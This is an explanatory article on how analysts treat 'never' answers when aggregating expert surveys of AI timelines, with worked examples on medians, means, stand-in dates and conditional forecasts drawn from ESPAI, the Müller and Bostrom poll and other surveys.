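# How "never" answers are handled when AI timeline surveys are aggregated

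## How timeline surveys ask for dates, and what a "never" answer means

In an AI timeline survey, people who work on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach a stated level of ability, usually some version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Definitions of HLMI differ. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some ESPAI respondents are instead asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Readers mostly remember one year from such a survey. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, that year was 2047, when the combined chance reaches 50%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

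Some respondents answer "never", or something equivalent, instead of giving a year. Analysts can drop these answers, replace them with a very late date, or treat them as probability that the event does not happen. Which option makes sense depends partly on the question, because "never" can mean anything from mild doubt that the event will happen to near certainty that it won't.

### The cumulative curve

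A forecast of an uncertain date spreads probability over many years. Analysts usually draw it as a cumulative curve, or cumulative distribution function (CDF). For each year *t*, the curve gives *F*(*t*), the probability that the event has happened by then. It can rise or stay level but cannot fall. The 10th percentile is the year the curve first reaches 10%, and the median is the year it first reaches 50%. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities.

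Suppose a respondent in 2025 thinks HLMI will arrive in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 or 2120, each equally likely. Their cumulative probability curve rises 20 percentage points at each date. It first reaches 10% in 2030, 50% in 2050 (the median) and 90% in 2120. The mean is 2060, later than the median because 2120 is so far from the other dates.

Now put "never" in place of 2120. The curve climbs to 80% in 2060 and stays there for good. The median is still 2050, but the curve has no 90% date any more, and it has no mean either. This respondent has a *never mass* of 20%, which is the probability they give to the event not happening at any date. The highest value the curve can reach is its *ceiling*:

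ceiling = 1 − never mass

Here the ceiling is 80%.

Late dates also raise the mean of a whole group's answers above the median. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2012–13 poll in which the 50% dates had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. The mean was so much later because respondents could name dates centuries away but none before the present.

### Two ways to ask

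Respondents to timeline surveys give three year-probability pairs rather than a whole curve, and they do so in one of two ways. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains both. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents fill in the number of years until they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. In the fixed-years version, they fill in how likely it is that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL, the last horizon is 50 years. The 40 is an old mistake that AI Impacts kept so that its surveys would stay comparable.

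The respondent in the example, with 2120 as the last date, would answer the fixed-probabilities question with 5, 25 and 95 years, and the fixed-years question with 20%, 40% and 80%. Both sets of answers come from the same curve, so Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two versions logically equivalent, but they report that their respondents did not treat them that way. Fixed-years questions produce later forecasts. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away among people who got the fixed-years version and 17 years away among people who got the fixed-probabilities version. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the ESPAI researchers randomly assign respondents to one version and combine the results.

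Only the fixed-probabilities version lets respondents show that they assign some probability to the event never happening. When "never" replaces 2120 in the example, the fixed-probabilities answers change from 5, 25 and 95 years to 5 years, 25 years and "never", while the fixed-years answers stay the same.

### The forms that "never" takes

Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a menu of years from 2012 to 5000 and a box marked "never". ESPAI has no such box, and its fixed-probabilities questions have an empty field followed by the word "years", so respondents who think the probability will never reach the stated value have to type something. Some typed "never" or "infinity". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) took these answers to mean that the probability would never reach the stated value, or would do so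 only infinitely far in the future, and entered them as 100 million years.

Few respondents to the 2023 survey seem to have made the effort to give a "never" answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the survey's answers before fitting any curves to them. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. If each "never" was counted as 100 million years, fewer than one answer in 200 was "never". In the Müller and Bostrom poll, where "never" took one click, 16.5% of respondents chose it at the 90% question. The layout of the form probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two surveys reached different people a decade apart and defined HLMI differently.

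Other respondents type an enormous number. For a 50% chance of HLMI, Adamczewski's table has a median of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. Roughly 850 people answered that version, and about 85% of them wrote 50 years or less. The high mean must come from a few people who typed very large numbers themselves, because even one "never" entered as 100 million years would have lifted it above 100,000. It is impossible to tell from the numbers whether these people meant a real date or a sarcastic "never".

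A multiple-choice question can offer "never" as an answer. At the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years", according to the results that Müller and Bostrom reprint. A "never" vote of this kind doesn't include a probability, so a voter who thought the event 40% likely to happen some day and a voter who thought it impossible could both have chosen it.

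A survey can also ask directly for the probability that an event will never happen. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that did this for a different event, the arrival of AI systems with subjective experience. The median probability that such systems will never exist was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among a sample of US adults. The fixed-probabilities question in the same survey did not accept "never" as an answer, which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made the dates earlier and less reliable. Their figures support this concern, because at least half of the public sample gave "never" a chance of 25% or more, and anyone who believes that has no date by which the chance reaches 90%. Respondents had to give one anyway, and the public's median date for a 90% chance was 2075.

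The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports the probability that a milestone arrives separately from its expected date. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 80% that a broad AI milestone arrives this century, and a median year of 2047. That year is a *conditional forecast*, which assumes the milestone arrives within the century. The remaining 20% includes both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

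### How much a "never" implies

At a fixed-probabilities question, the meaning of "never" follows from the ceiling. A respondent who answers "never" at the *p*% question believes the curve does not get as high as *p*%. The ceiling is then below *p*%, so

never mass > 100% − *p*%

At the 90% question, "never" means only that the respondent sees at least a 10% chance that HLMI will never arrive. Someone who is 85% sure that HLMI will arrive, and expects it quite soon, should still answer "never" there. At the 10% question, "never" implies at least a 90% chance that HLMI will never arrive, which is close to a flat denial. As expected, the number of "never" clicks in the Müller and Bostrom poll rises with the threshold, from 2 at the 10% question to 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%.

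The three answers together put the never mass within a range:

| Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | Never mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| date | date | date | 10% or less |
| date | date | never | above 10%, at most 50% |
| date | never | never | above 50%, at most 90% |
| never | never | never | above 90% |

The ranges are wide enough that a respondent in the second row may think HLMI is nearly certain or only about 50% likely. Even a respondent who gives dates for all three answers may see up to a 10% probability that HLMI will never arrive.

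The meaning of "never" also depends on what respondents were told to assume. The HLMI question in ESPAI includes an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so a "never" there should not reflect fear of a war or a collapse of civilization. The FAOL question has no such instruction, so the probability given to "never" can include those cases.

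Fixed-years answers give only an upper limit on the probability a respondent assigns to "never". If the respondent gives a probability of *q* at the longest horizon, the limit is 1 − *q*. A respondent who gives 60% within 50 years, for example, assigns at most 40% to "never" and possibly none. For a respondent who gives 0% at every horizon, the limit is 100%, so the answer can't be treated as a "never". Someone who gives 0% within 50 years could be certain that the event will happen in year 80, or certain that it never will.

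Such zeros are common. In the 2023 answers about FAOL, the 15th percentile was 0% at 10, 20 and 50 years, so at least about 15% of the people who got the fixed-years version saw no chance of FAOL within 50 years. Respondents were randomly split in half between the two versions, so the fixed-probabilities answers help to show what these people may have had in mind. At least about 15% of the people who got that version put even a 10% chance of FAOL 100 or more years away. By the same arithmetic as before, at most about one in 200 answers to that question were "never", so nearly all of these very late answers were numbers. Many of the zeros therefore probably came from people who also expected FAOL very late, and an analyst who recorded them all as "never" would greatly overstate the never mass.

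### From answers to a date

Getting from several hundred sets of three answers to one headline year takes four steps.

1. **Clean the answers.** The ESPAI researchers strip out stray percent signs, convert a typed "2033" into a number of years, and discard sets in which the probability falls as time passes. They also have to decide here what to do with "never".
2. **Fit a curve to each person.** Three points leave the rest of the curve open, so the analyst picks a family of curves and finds the member that passes closest to the points. ESPAI uses the gamma curve, which always rises to 100% in the end.
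3. **Combine the curves.** The usual method is to average all the individual probabilities at each year. Taking the middle one at each year is an alternative.
4. **Read off a date.** The headline is normally the year in which the group's curve crosses 50%.

Only half of the respondents name a 50% date themselves. Adamczewski points out that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers can only be combined into one estimate as full curves. Fitting those curves requires an assumption about the parts that nobody described. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran a similar survey in 2019, concede in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that a curve which must end at 100% is strictly speaking wrong for respondents who think HLMI may never come. A "never" answer that is kept during data cleaning can therefore still be lost when the curve is fitted.

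An invented panel of ten people makes the effect of these choices easy to follow. Asked for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, they answer:

2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060, 2080, 2100, never, never

If "never" counts as later than any date, the two middle answers are 2050 and 2060, so the median is 2055. We can find the median by putting the answers in order, but we can't calculate the mean because two of the ten answers have no numerical value.

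Two people in ten answered "never" to the 50% question, so each of them must think the probability that HLMI will never arrive is between 50% and 100%. For each of the other eight, that probability is between zero and 50%, since a person who names a 50% date can still doubt that HLMI will arrive. The panel's average could therefore be anything from just over 10% to 60%, and the 20% share of "never" answers is not the same as that average. The panel's answers to the 10% and 90% questions would narrow the range.

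## Leaving "never" answers out

The simplest way to handle "never" answers is to drop them and take the median of the rest. On the ten-person panel, this leaves eight dates. The middle two are 2045 and 2050, so the median is 2047.5. If the two "never" answers stay in and count as later than any date, the median is 2055.

The median for the whole panel is 2055, meaning that half of its ten members expect HLMI to have at least a 50% chance of existing by then. The median of 2047.5 covers only the eight members who think the chance will ever reach 50%. It is therefore a kind of conditional forecast, but a reader who sees the number alone will take it for the view of all ten.

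### Finding the full-sample median

An analyst who has the dated answers and the number of "never" answers can work out the median of the full sample. Suppose *N* people answer and a share *q* of them say "never". Going through the answers from earliest to latest, the full-sample median is the point where half of them, *N*/2, have gone by. If *q* is below one half, those *N*/2 answers are all dates, because the "never" answers come last. There are (1 − *q*)*N* dated answers in total, so the earliest *N*/2 make up this share of them:

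(*N*/2) / ((1 − *q*)*N*) = 0.5 / (1 − *q*)

The full-sample median is therefore the 0.5/(1 − *q*) quantile of the dated answers. On the panel, *q* is 0.2, which gives 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is five of the eight dates, so the median lies between the fifth date, 2050, and the sixth, 2060. Their midpoint is 2055, as before.

| Share answering "never" | Where the full-sample median falls among the dated answers |
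|---|---|
| 0% | 50th percentile |
| 5% | 53rd percentile |
| 10% | 56th percentile |
| 20% | 63rd percentile |
| 30% | 71st percentile |
| 40% | 83rd percentile |
| 45% | 91st percentile |
| over 50% | nowhere, because the median is "never" |

The number of years this adds depends on how far apart the dates are. Dates in timeline surveys tend to thin out as they get later, so each extra "never" answer tends to move the full-sample median by more years. If two more people on the panel answered "never", the full-sample median would move from 2055 to 2070. Another two would move it to 2090. The median of the dated answers would stay at 2047.5 in both cases.

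The dated-only median can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the panelist who said 2100 switches to "never". Seven dates are left, and the middle one is 2045. The forecast would appear to move two and a half years earlier between the two rounds, although the only change was that one panelist became more sceptical. The full-sample median stays at 2055.

### What the result is conditional on

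A true conditional forecast starts from a person's whole cumulative curve. To get the curve that assumes arrival, we divide the original by its ceiling:

*F*(*t*, assuming arrival) = *F*(*t*) / ceiling

The respondent from the previous section gives a 20% chance each to 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and "never", so their curve stops at 80%. Assuming that HLMI arrives, each of the four dates has a 25% chance. This moves the median from 2050 to 2040 and gives the curve a 90% date, 2060, which it lacked when it stopped at 80%.

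Dropping "never" answers applies the same division to a group, dividing the number of people who named a year up to *t* by the number who named any year. The result is not a true conditional forecast, because the answers are points on people's own curves rather than single guesses at the date, and *q* counts people rather than probability. For example, the respondent above would answer "never" to the 90% question, so an analyst who drops such answers would exclude this person entirely, even though their conditional 90% date is 2060.

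Excluding "never" answers from the 90% question gives the median date among respondents who are at least 90% sure that HLMI will arrive. Those respondents may well expect HLMI sooner than the others, even if both groups assume it will arrive.

### A poll with a "never" box

The best-known survey to exclude "never" answers is Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the 170 who responded, 72 were from the AGI conferences. In this poll, HLMI meant a machine that could do most jobs no worse than an average person.

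Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means and listed them separately. The last column below applies the 0.5/(1 − *q*) rule to their counts.

| Probability of HLMI | Median of dated answers | "Never" answers | Share of 170 | Where the full-sample median falls among the dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 | 1.2% | 51st percentile |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 | 4.1% | 52nd percentile |
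| 90% | 2075 | 28 | 16.5% | 60th percentile |

This assumes that all 170 people answered all three parts, which fits the published percentages. In that case, 142 people would have given a date at 90%, and the median of the full sample would be close to the 60th percentile of those dates, since 0.5/0.835 is about 0.6.

Excluding "never" answers therefore makes little difference to the medians of 2022 and 2040. The full-sample median for 90% is probably later than 2075, but the published tables give only medians, means and standard deviations, which are not enough to calculate how much later. The dated answers varied widely, with a mean of 2183 and a standard deviation of 396 years. Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers on a companion website, so anyone with that file can work out the exact year.

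Müller and Bostrom also say, next to the "never" counts, that the averages exclude these answers. Their abstract is less careful and reports a nine in ten chance of HLMI by 2075 without mentioning the 28 people who answered "never". Later accounts often repeat the date with the same omission. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* and Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) both list the three medians without the "never" counts.

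Walsh then compares the poll with his own survey, which offered a list of years up to 2100 followed by "after 2100" and "never". Among readers of a news website, the median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was 2060, which he compares with the poll's 2075. He does not say whether his medians included "never" answers. If they did, he was comparing a median for everybody with a median for people who had named a year, and the real gap between the two groups was wider than 15 years. The median date for a 90% chance was 2109 among his AI experts and 2118 among his robotics experts. Both are later than any year on the list, so Walsh must have given "after 2100" a numerical value that he doesn't state.

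Some sceptics did not answer the surveys at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, refused to take part in the 2012–13 poll and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom worried about such refusals and pressed 28 non-respondents to reply. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three replies are too few to rule that out.

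### Different people in each column

Anyone who answers "never" at 50% should also answer "never" at 90%. If all respondents to the poll were consistent, the 28 people who ticked "never" at 90% include the seven who ticked it at 50%. The other 21 helped to determine the 2040 date but had no influence on the 2075 date. The 2075 date therefore comes from a smaller group that excludes some of the doubters, so the two dates are not points on a single group's curve.

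Leaving out "never" answers can make a group's median date for a 90% chance of HLMI earlier than its median date for a 50% chance. In a group of five, for example, three sceptics might give 2100 for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance, while two optimists give 2040 and 2050. The median date for a 50% chance is then 2100, but without the "never" answers, the median date for a 90% chance is 2050.

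| | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three sceptics | 2100 | never |
| Each of two optimists | 2040 | 2050 |
| Median of dated answers | 2100 | 2050 |
| Median of all answers | 2100 | never |

After the "never" answers are excluded, the group appears to reach 90% fifty years before it reaches 50%, which is impossible for a cumulative curve. When one respondent gives dates in this order, analysts treat the response as a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues removed 12 responses from their 2019 survey for this reason. Here each respondent's answers are consistent, and the analyst creates the contradiction by excluding some of them.

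The medians in the 2012–13 poll are in the right order because far fewer people answered "never", but leaving those answers out probably still has a weaker form of the same effect. If the people who dropped out at 90% would otherwise have given some of the later years, the 35-year gap between the 50% median (2040) and the 90% median (2075) is too small, and the group looks more certain about the timing than it was.

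An analyst can avoid the mismatch by removing anyone who says "never" at any threshold from all three columns. The columns then describe the same people, so their medians can't cross. But this narrows the sample. In the group of five, only the optimists would be left, and the 50% date would be 2040 instead of 2100.

### Other surveys that left people out

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, seem to have left some respondents out of all three medians. They polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011 and told them to feel free to answer "never". Of 35 responses, two implied that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and three implied an eventual probability between 50% and 90%. "The remaining responses", presumably 30, had medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 30 is uncertain because the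 report also gives the latest answer to each question "besides 'Never'", which could mean that some "never" answers were still included.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give quartiles, which put a limit on how much leaving out five people could change the median. The median of 35 answers is the 18th. If the five rank last, it is the 18th of the 30 dates, which falls between their median and their third quartile. For a 90% chance, that is between 2150 and 2250. For a 50% chance, the full-sample median can't be later than the third quartile of 2080, and for a 10% chance it can't be later than 2030. These last two limits are looser than necessary, since three of the five people should have had dates to give at 10% and 50%. Even with these loose limits, the range grows from two years for a 10% chance to a century for a 90% chance.

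It is harder to tell what happened to "never" answers in an earlier survey. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009 about four milestones, the last of which was superhuman intelligence. For passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Neither *AGI-09 Survey* nor the researchers' own magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), explains how "never" answers were handled.

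A blog post about the magazine article, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports nine "never" answers out of 21 for superhuman intelligence and 11 predictions that it would arrive by the 2040s. The last person presumably named a later date. The full-sample median is therefore the 11th of the 12 dates, the latest prediction that falls by the 2040s. If one of those 11 people had said "never", the median would have moved to that later date. If two had, there would have been no median date. In both cases, the median of the dated answers alone would have stayed among the earlier predictions.

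Goertzel and colleagues report that all 21 respondents gave some of the milestones at least a 10% chance of being reached within a few decades, so even those who doubted superhuman intelligence did not reject everything on the list.

Zhang and colleagues dropped two responses to their 2019 survey because they contained "unintelligible text rather than numeric values". They do not say what the text was, but it seems unlikely to have been "never", which is intelligible. Dropping the responses would hardly matter even if both were "never", because they would come from only 0.7% of the 298 people otherwise included, and the full-sample median would be at about the 50.3rd percentile of the dated answers.

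The same survey lost 214 of its 524 responses because people did not answer the forecasting questions. Some of them may have thought HLMI would never arrive and left the page blank because it had only number fields. Others may have had no time or wish to make a forecast, and nobody can now separate the two groups.

Summaries of interviews can also leave people out. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts around 2011 and 2012, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) gives medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for those who answered the timeline question fully in numbers. These medians exclude experts who answered in words, who could have been firm sceptics or simply disliked the question.

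The median is less sensitive to leaving out "never" answers in multiple-choice polls. In a 2016 poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which Walsh describes, 80 fellows of an AI association said when they expected superintelligence. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Leaving out the "never" answers raises the share for 10 to 25 years to 10% and the share for more than 25 years to 90%. The median answer is "more than 25 years" either way, because that option is so broad.

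### When a conditional date is useful

A conditional date, which assumes that HLMI will arrive, is still useful to someone who wants to know how much time there would be to prepare for it. An average date also has to be conditional, because any chance that HLMI never arrives makes the average infinite or undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about AGI. Its author had previously assumed that people who quote a "timeline" mean the expected date.

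According to the post, "timeline" could still mean either the mean assuming AGI arrives or the median. The author guesses that most people mean the median. The two can differ even for one person. For the respondent who gives a 20% chance each to 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and "never", the median is 2050, the conditional mean is 2045 and the conditional median is 2040. All three could be called a "timeline", so the author suggests saying which measure is used and mentioning any real chance of "never" next to the date.

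Another reason to drop "never" answers is that some may not be meant as forecasts. A respondent may tick "never" to object to the question or to the idea of human-level intelligence. There is a hint in the 2012–13 poll that people use such boxes loosely. In its first question, about which research approaches might lead to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this rules HLMI out. Yet only two people later answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, so nearly all of the 30 must have either given a year or left the field empty.

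It is hard to know which "never" answers to drop, because some are protests and others are forecasts. Dropping a protest answer treats the person as a non-respondent. This assumes that their real view is much like everyone else's, which is a poor assumption about someone who answered "never". A follow-up question about the probability that HLMI will ever arrive would separate protests from forecasts, but an analyst who has only the ticked box has to guess.

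A survey can avoid most of these problems by putting the condition in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

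The median expert gave the condition an 80% probability and, assuming it holds, named 2050 as the median year. The experts' conditional forecast was 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' answers were similar, at 80% and 2047.

Because the Forecasting Research Institute published the 80%, readers can remove the condition themselves by multiplying:

| Year | Experts' chance by then, assuming AGI before 2100 | Chance by then without the assumption |
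|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Without the assumption that AGI will come, its chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is the same calculation as for the panel of ten, except that the 20% is now a probability instead of a share of people. The conditional chance reaches 62.5% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying one group median by another, and the panelists who named early years may also have been the most confident that AGI will come.

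The difference of about seven years is easy to miss because the institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast, and the assumption appears only in the text below. A panel that gave AGI just a 40% chance of arriving this century could have produced the same conditional median. That panel would have put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20%, and its probability would not have reached 50% this century.

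## Replacing "never" with an infinite or very late date

An analyst can keep respondents who answered "never" in the sample by replacing each "never" with a very late date. This *stand-in date* might be 2100, the year 5000 or 100 million years from now. The choice of date rarely affects the median but largely determines the mean.

Eight of the ten panelists gave dates between 2030 and 2100, and two answered "never". The table shows the median and mean of all ten answers with each of five replacements for "never". The 100 million years is counted from 2025.

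| Stand-in for "never" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2050 | 2054 |
| 2100 | 2055 | 2064 |
| 3000 | 2055 | 2244 |
| 100,000,000 years away | 2055 | about 20 million years away |
| infinity | 2055 | infinite |

### Why the median hardly depends on the stand-in

A median depends only on the order of the answers. The panel's "never" answers come last whether we write them as 2100 or as infinity, so the middle two answers are still 2050 and 2060. Any stand-in date of 2060 or later gives the same median on this panel, but a stand-in of 2050 lowers it to 2050.

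The same reasoning applies to other percentiles. If a share *q* of the group says "never", every percentile below 1 − *q* is a real date, and the stand-in can't affect it. If 20% say "never", the stand-in doesn't affect the first quartile or the median, but the 90th percentile is the stand-in date itself.

The mean uses the size of every answer:

mean = (1 − *q*) × mean of dated answers + *q* × stand-in

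The panel's dated answers have a mean of 2055 and *q* is 0.2, so each year added to the stand-in makes the mean 0.2 years later. An analyst can get any mean after 2055 by choosing a suitable stand-in. A stand-in of 2280, for example, gives a mean of exactly 2100. In the Müller and Bostrom poll, counting the 28 "never" answers at the 90% level as the year 5000, the last year on the menu, would move the mean from 2183 to about 2647.

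Adamczewski found this problem in the 2023 ESPAI answers. For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. He concluded that averaging years would put the date for any probability of the event almost infinitely far away, because answers can be arbitrarily late. The published code for his analysis, *espai* by tadamcz, still includes the mean of years among its five ways of combining forecasts.

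A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the waiting times, depends far less on the stand-in than the ordinary mean does. On the panel, it gives 2053 with a stand-in of 2100 and 2496 with a stand-in of 100 million years.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the earliest and latest answers and averages the rest. It avoids the problem if the share dropped from the late end is at least as large as the share of "never" answers. Dropping two answers from each end of the panel removes both "never" answers and leaves a mean of 2062.5, whatever the stand-in. If we drop only one from each end, a "never" stays in and the mean still depends on the stand-in.

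### When half the group says "never"

The median fails when half of the sample says "never", and it gives little warning beforehand. Suppose the panel's latest dates turn into "never" one at a time, beginning with 2100:

| "Never" answers out of ten | Middle two answers | Median with 2100 as the stand-in | Median with 100,000,000 years as the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2050 and 2060 | 2055 | 2055 |
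| 3 | 2050 and 2060 | 2055 | 2055 |
| 4 | 2050 and 2060 | 2055 | 2055 |
| 5 | 2050 and "never" | 2075 | about 50 million years away |
| 6 | "never" and "never" | 2100 | 100 million years away |

The median stays at 2055 as the number of "never" answers rises from two to four. With five, the median is halfway between a respondent's date and the stand-in. With six, it is the stand-in itself, so the group has no median date.

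A very late stand-in makes the failure obvious, because an analyst would notice a forecast of 50 million years before publishing it. A stand-in of 2100 is more dangerous here because it produces 2075 and then 2100, which both look like ordinary forecasts from a sceptical group. Infinity is the safest choice for an analyst who only needs a median, since the result is either a date that the answers support or no date.

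### The AI@50 poll

A median can also lack a date when fewer than half of the answers are "never". This happened in the 2006 AI@50 vote on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, for which Müller and Bostrom give the full results:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
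| Never | 50 | 41% |

The median of 123 votes is the 62nd. Only 23 people chose 50 years or less, so the 62nd vote is for "more than 50 years", and we know only that the median is after 2056. An analyst who counted that category as 75 years would get a median of 2081, and one who counted it as 200 years would get 2206. The medians of 2109 and 2118 in Walsh's survey probably have the same weakness.

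The AI@50 median was also fairly close to being "never". It would have been if 12 of the people who chose "more than 50 years" had chosen "never" instead.

With answers like these, it is better to report the share of people who chose a date within some limit, because that doesn't require assigning a date to "more than 50 years" or "never". At AI@50, 23 of 123 voters (19%) thought that machines could simulate human intelligence within 50 years.

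Participants also voted on when we would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. One question was about the brain's basic operations, or mental steps, and another was about its architecture, meaning how it organizes its control. For both, it matters whether we keep the "never" votes:

| Question | Votes | Share "never" | Median with "never" as the latest answer | Median without "never" |
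|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating all of human intelligence | 123 | 41% | more than 50 years | more than 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's basic operations | 89 | 21% | within 100 years or more | within 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's architecture | 110 | 14% | more than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |

The question with the most "never" votes is the only one whose median doesn't change. Its median is well inside a wide category, so dropping 50 votes doesn't move it out. On the question about the brain's basic operations, 44 of the 89 voters chose 50 years or less and the median is the 45th vote, so it only just falls in the later category. How much a multiple-choice median moves therefore depends on its position within its category as well as on the share of "never" votes.

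### The stand-ins in ESPAI

Grace and colleagues explain in the October 2025 journal version of their ESPAI results that in 2022 they replaced "never", "infinity" and similar answers with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. In 2023 they used 100 million years instead.

On the ten-person panel, the 2022 rule would replace both "never" answers with 2100, the latest date anyone named. This keeps the replacement date within the range of dates people gave, but one person's answer determines it. If that person had said 2500, both "never" answers would have become 2500 too. The rule also treats people who rule the event out the same as the person who expects it latest. The 2023 rule avoids the first problem because its replacement date is fixed.

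It isn't entirely clear which rule produced the 2022 figures in the journal article. One part of its appendix gives the separate rule for 2022, but a later part, on preparing the data from both surveys, mentions only the 100 million years. The researchers may have reprocessed the 2022 answers. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues note that small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 date for HLMI from 2059 to 2060, but they don't link this to "never" answers.

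Ordinary means from 2022 and 2023 wouldn't be comparable if the two surveys used different stand-ins for "never", since part of any change would come from the switch. Grace and colleagues used trimmed means of the fixed-probabilities answers to test whether forecasts had moved between the surveys. By this measure, the wait for a 50% chance fell by about 12 years for HLMI and about 38 years for FAOL. The stand-ins can't have influenced these results if the trimming removed all the "never" answers.

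AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024, and Grace's *FAQ* (2025) described its results as coming soon. Anyone comparing raw answers across the surveys will need to know what value the 2024 survey used in place of "never".

### Answers that ESPAI removed

The ESPAI researchers replaced an answer with a stand-in only if they recognized it as a "never". They removed other unusable answers, and Grace and colleagues give the numbers for all the questions about when a milestone will be reached:

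| Reason for removing the answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell as time passed | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100%, and the person had given falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Total answers checked | 5,218 | 17,793 |

Each answer here is a set of three year-probability pairs, and the questions include individual tasks and occupations as well as HLMI and FAOL.

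The 95 answers without a numeric year are the most similar to "never". The researchers kept written answers whose meaning was unambiguous, for example by changing "<20" to 20, and removed the rest. Someone had to decide which phrases were equivalent to "never", and a reply such as "not in my lifetime" or "very unlikely" could be classified either way. Even if all 95 were counted as a form of "never", they would make up only about 0.5% of the answers.

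The 568 incomplete answers may include more sceptics. A respondent who gives dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, but thinks the chance will never reach 90%, may leave the last field empty. The whole set then counts as incomplete, so the two dates they gave are lost. Incomplete sets made up about 3% of the total, but the published counts don't show how many came from sceptics.

People could also skip a question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the fixed-probabilities question about when machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher. Respondents who thought this would never happen had no obvious way to say so, which might explain some of the missing answers, but people may also have skipped the question because it was hard.

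Under another cleaning rule, the researchers treated any number of years between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year. This is almost always right, but if a sceptic in 2023 really meant 2,500 years, the rule would have changed the answer to 477 years. Such an error would hardly ever change the median, but it would change the mean.

### How many people typed "never"

Grace and colleagues don't say how many "never" answers they replaced in 2023, but the means in Adamczewski's table give a rough estimate. If *n* people answer a question, each "never" adds 100,000,000/*n* years to the mean. Ordinary answers of 20 or 100 years add almost nothing by comparison, so dividing the mean by this amount gives the approximate number of "never" answers.

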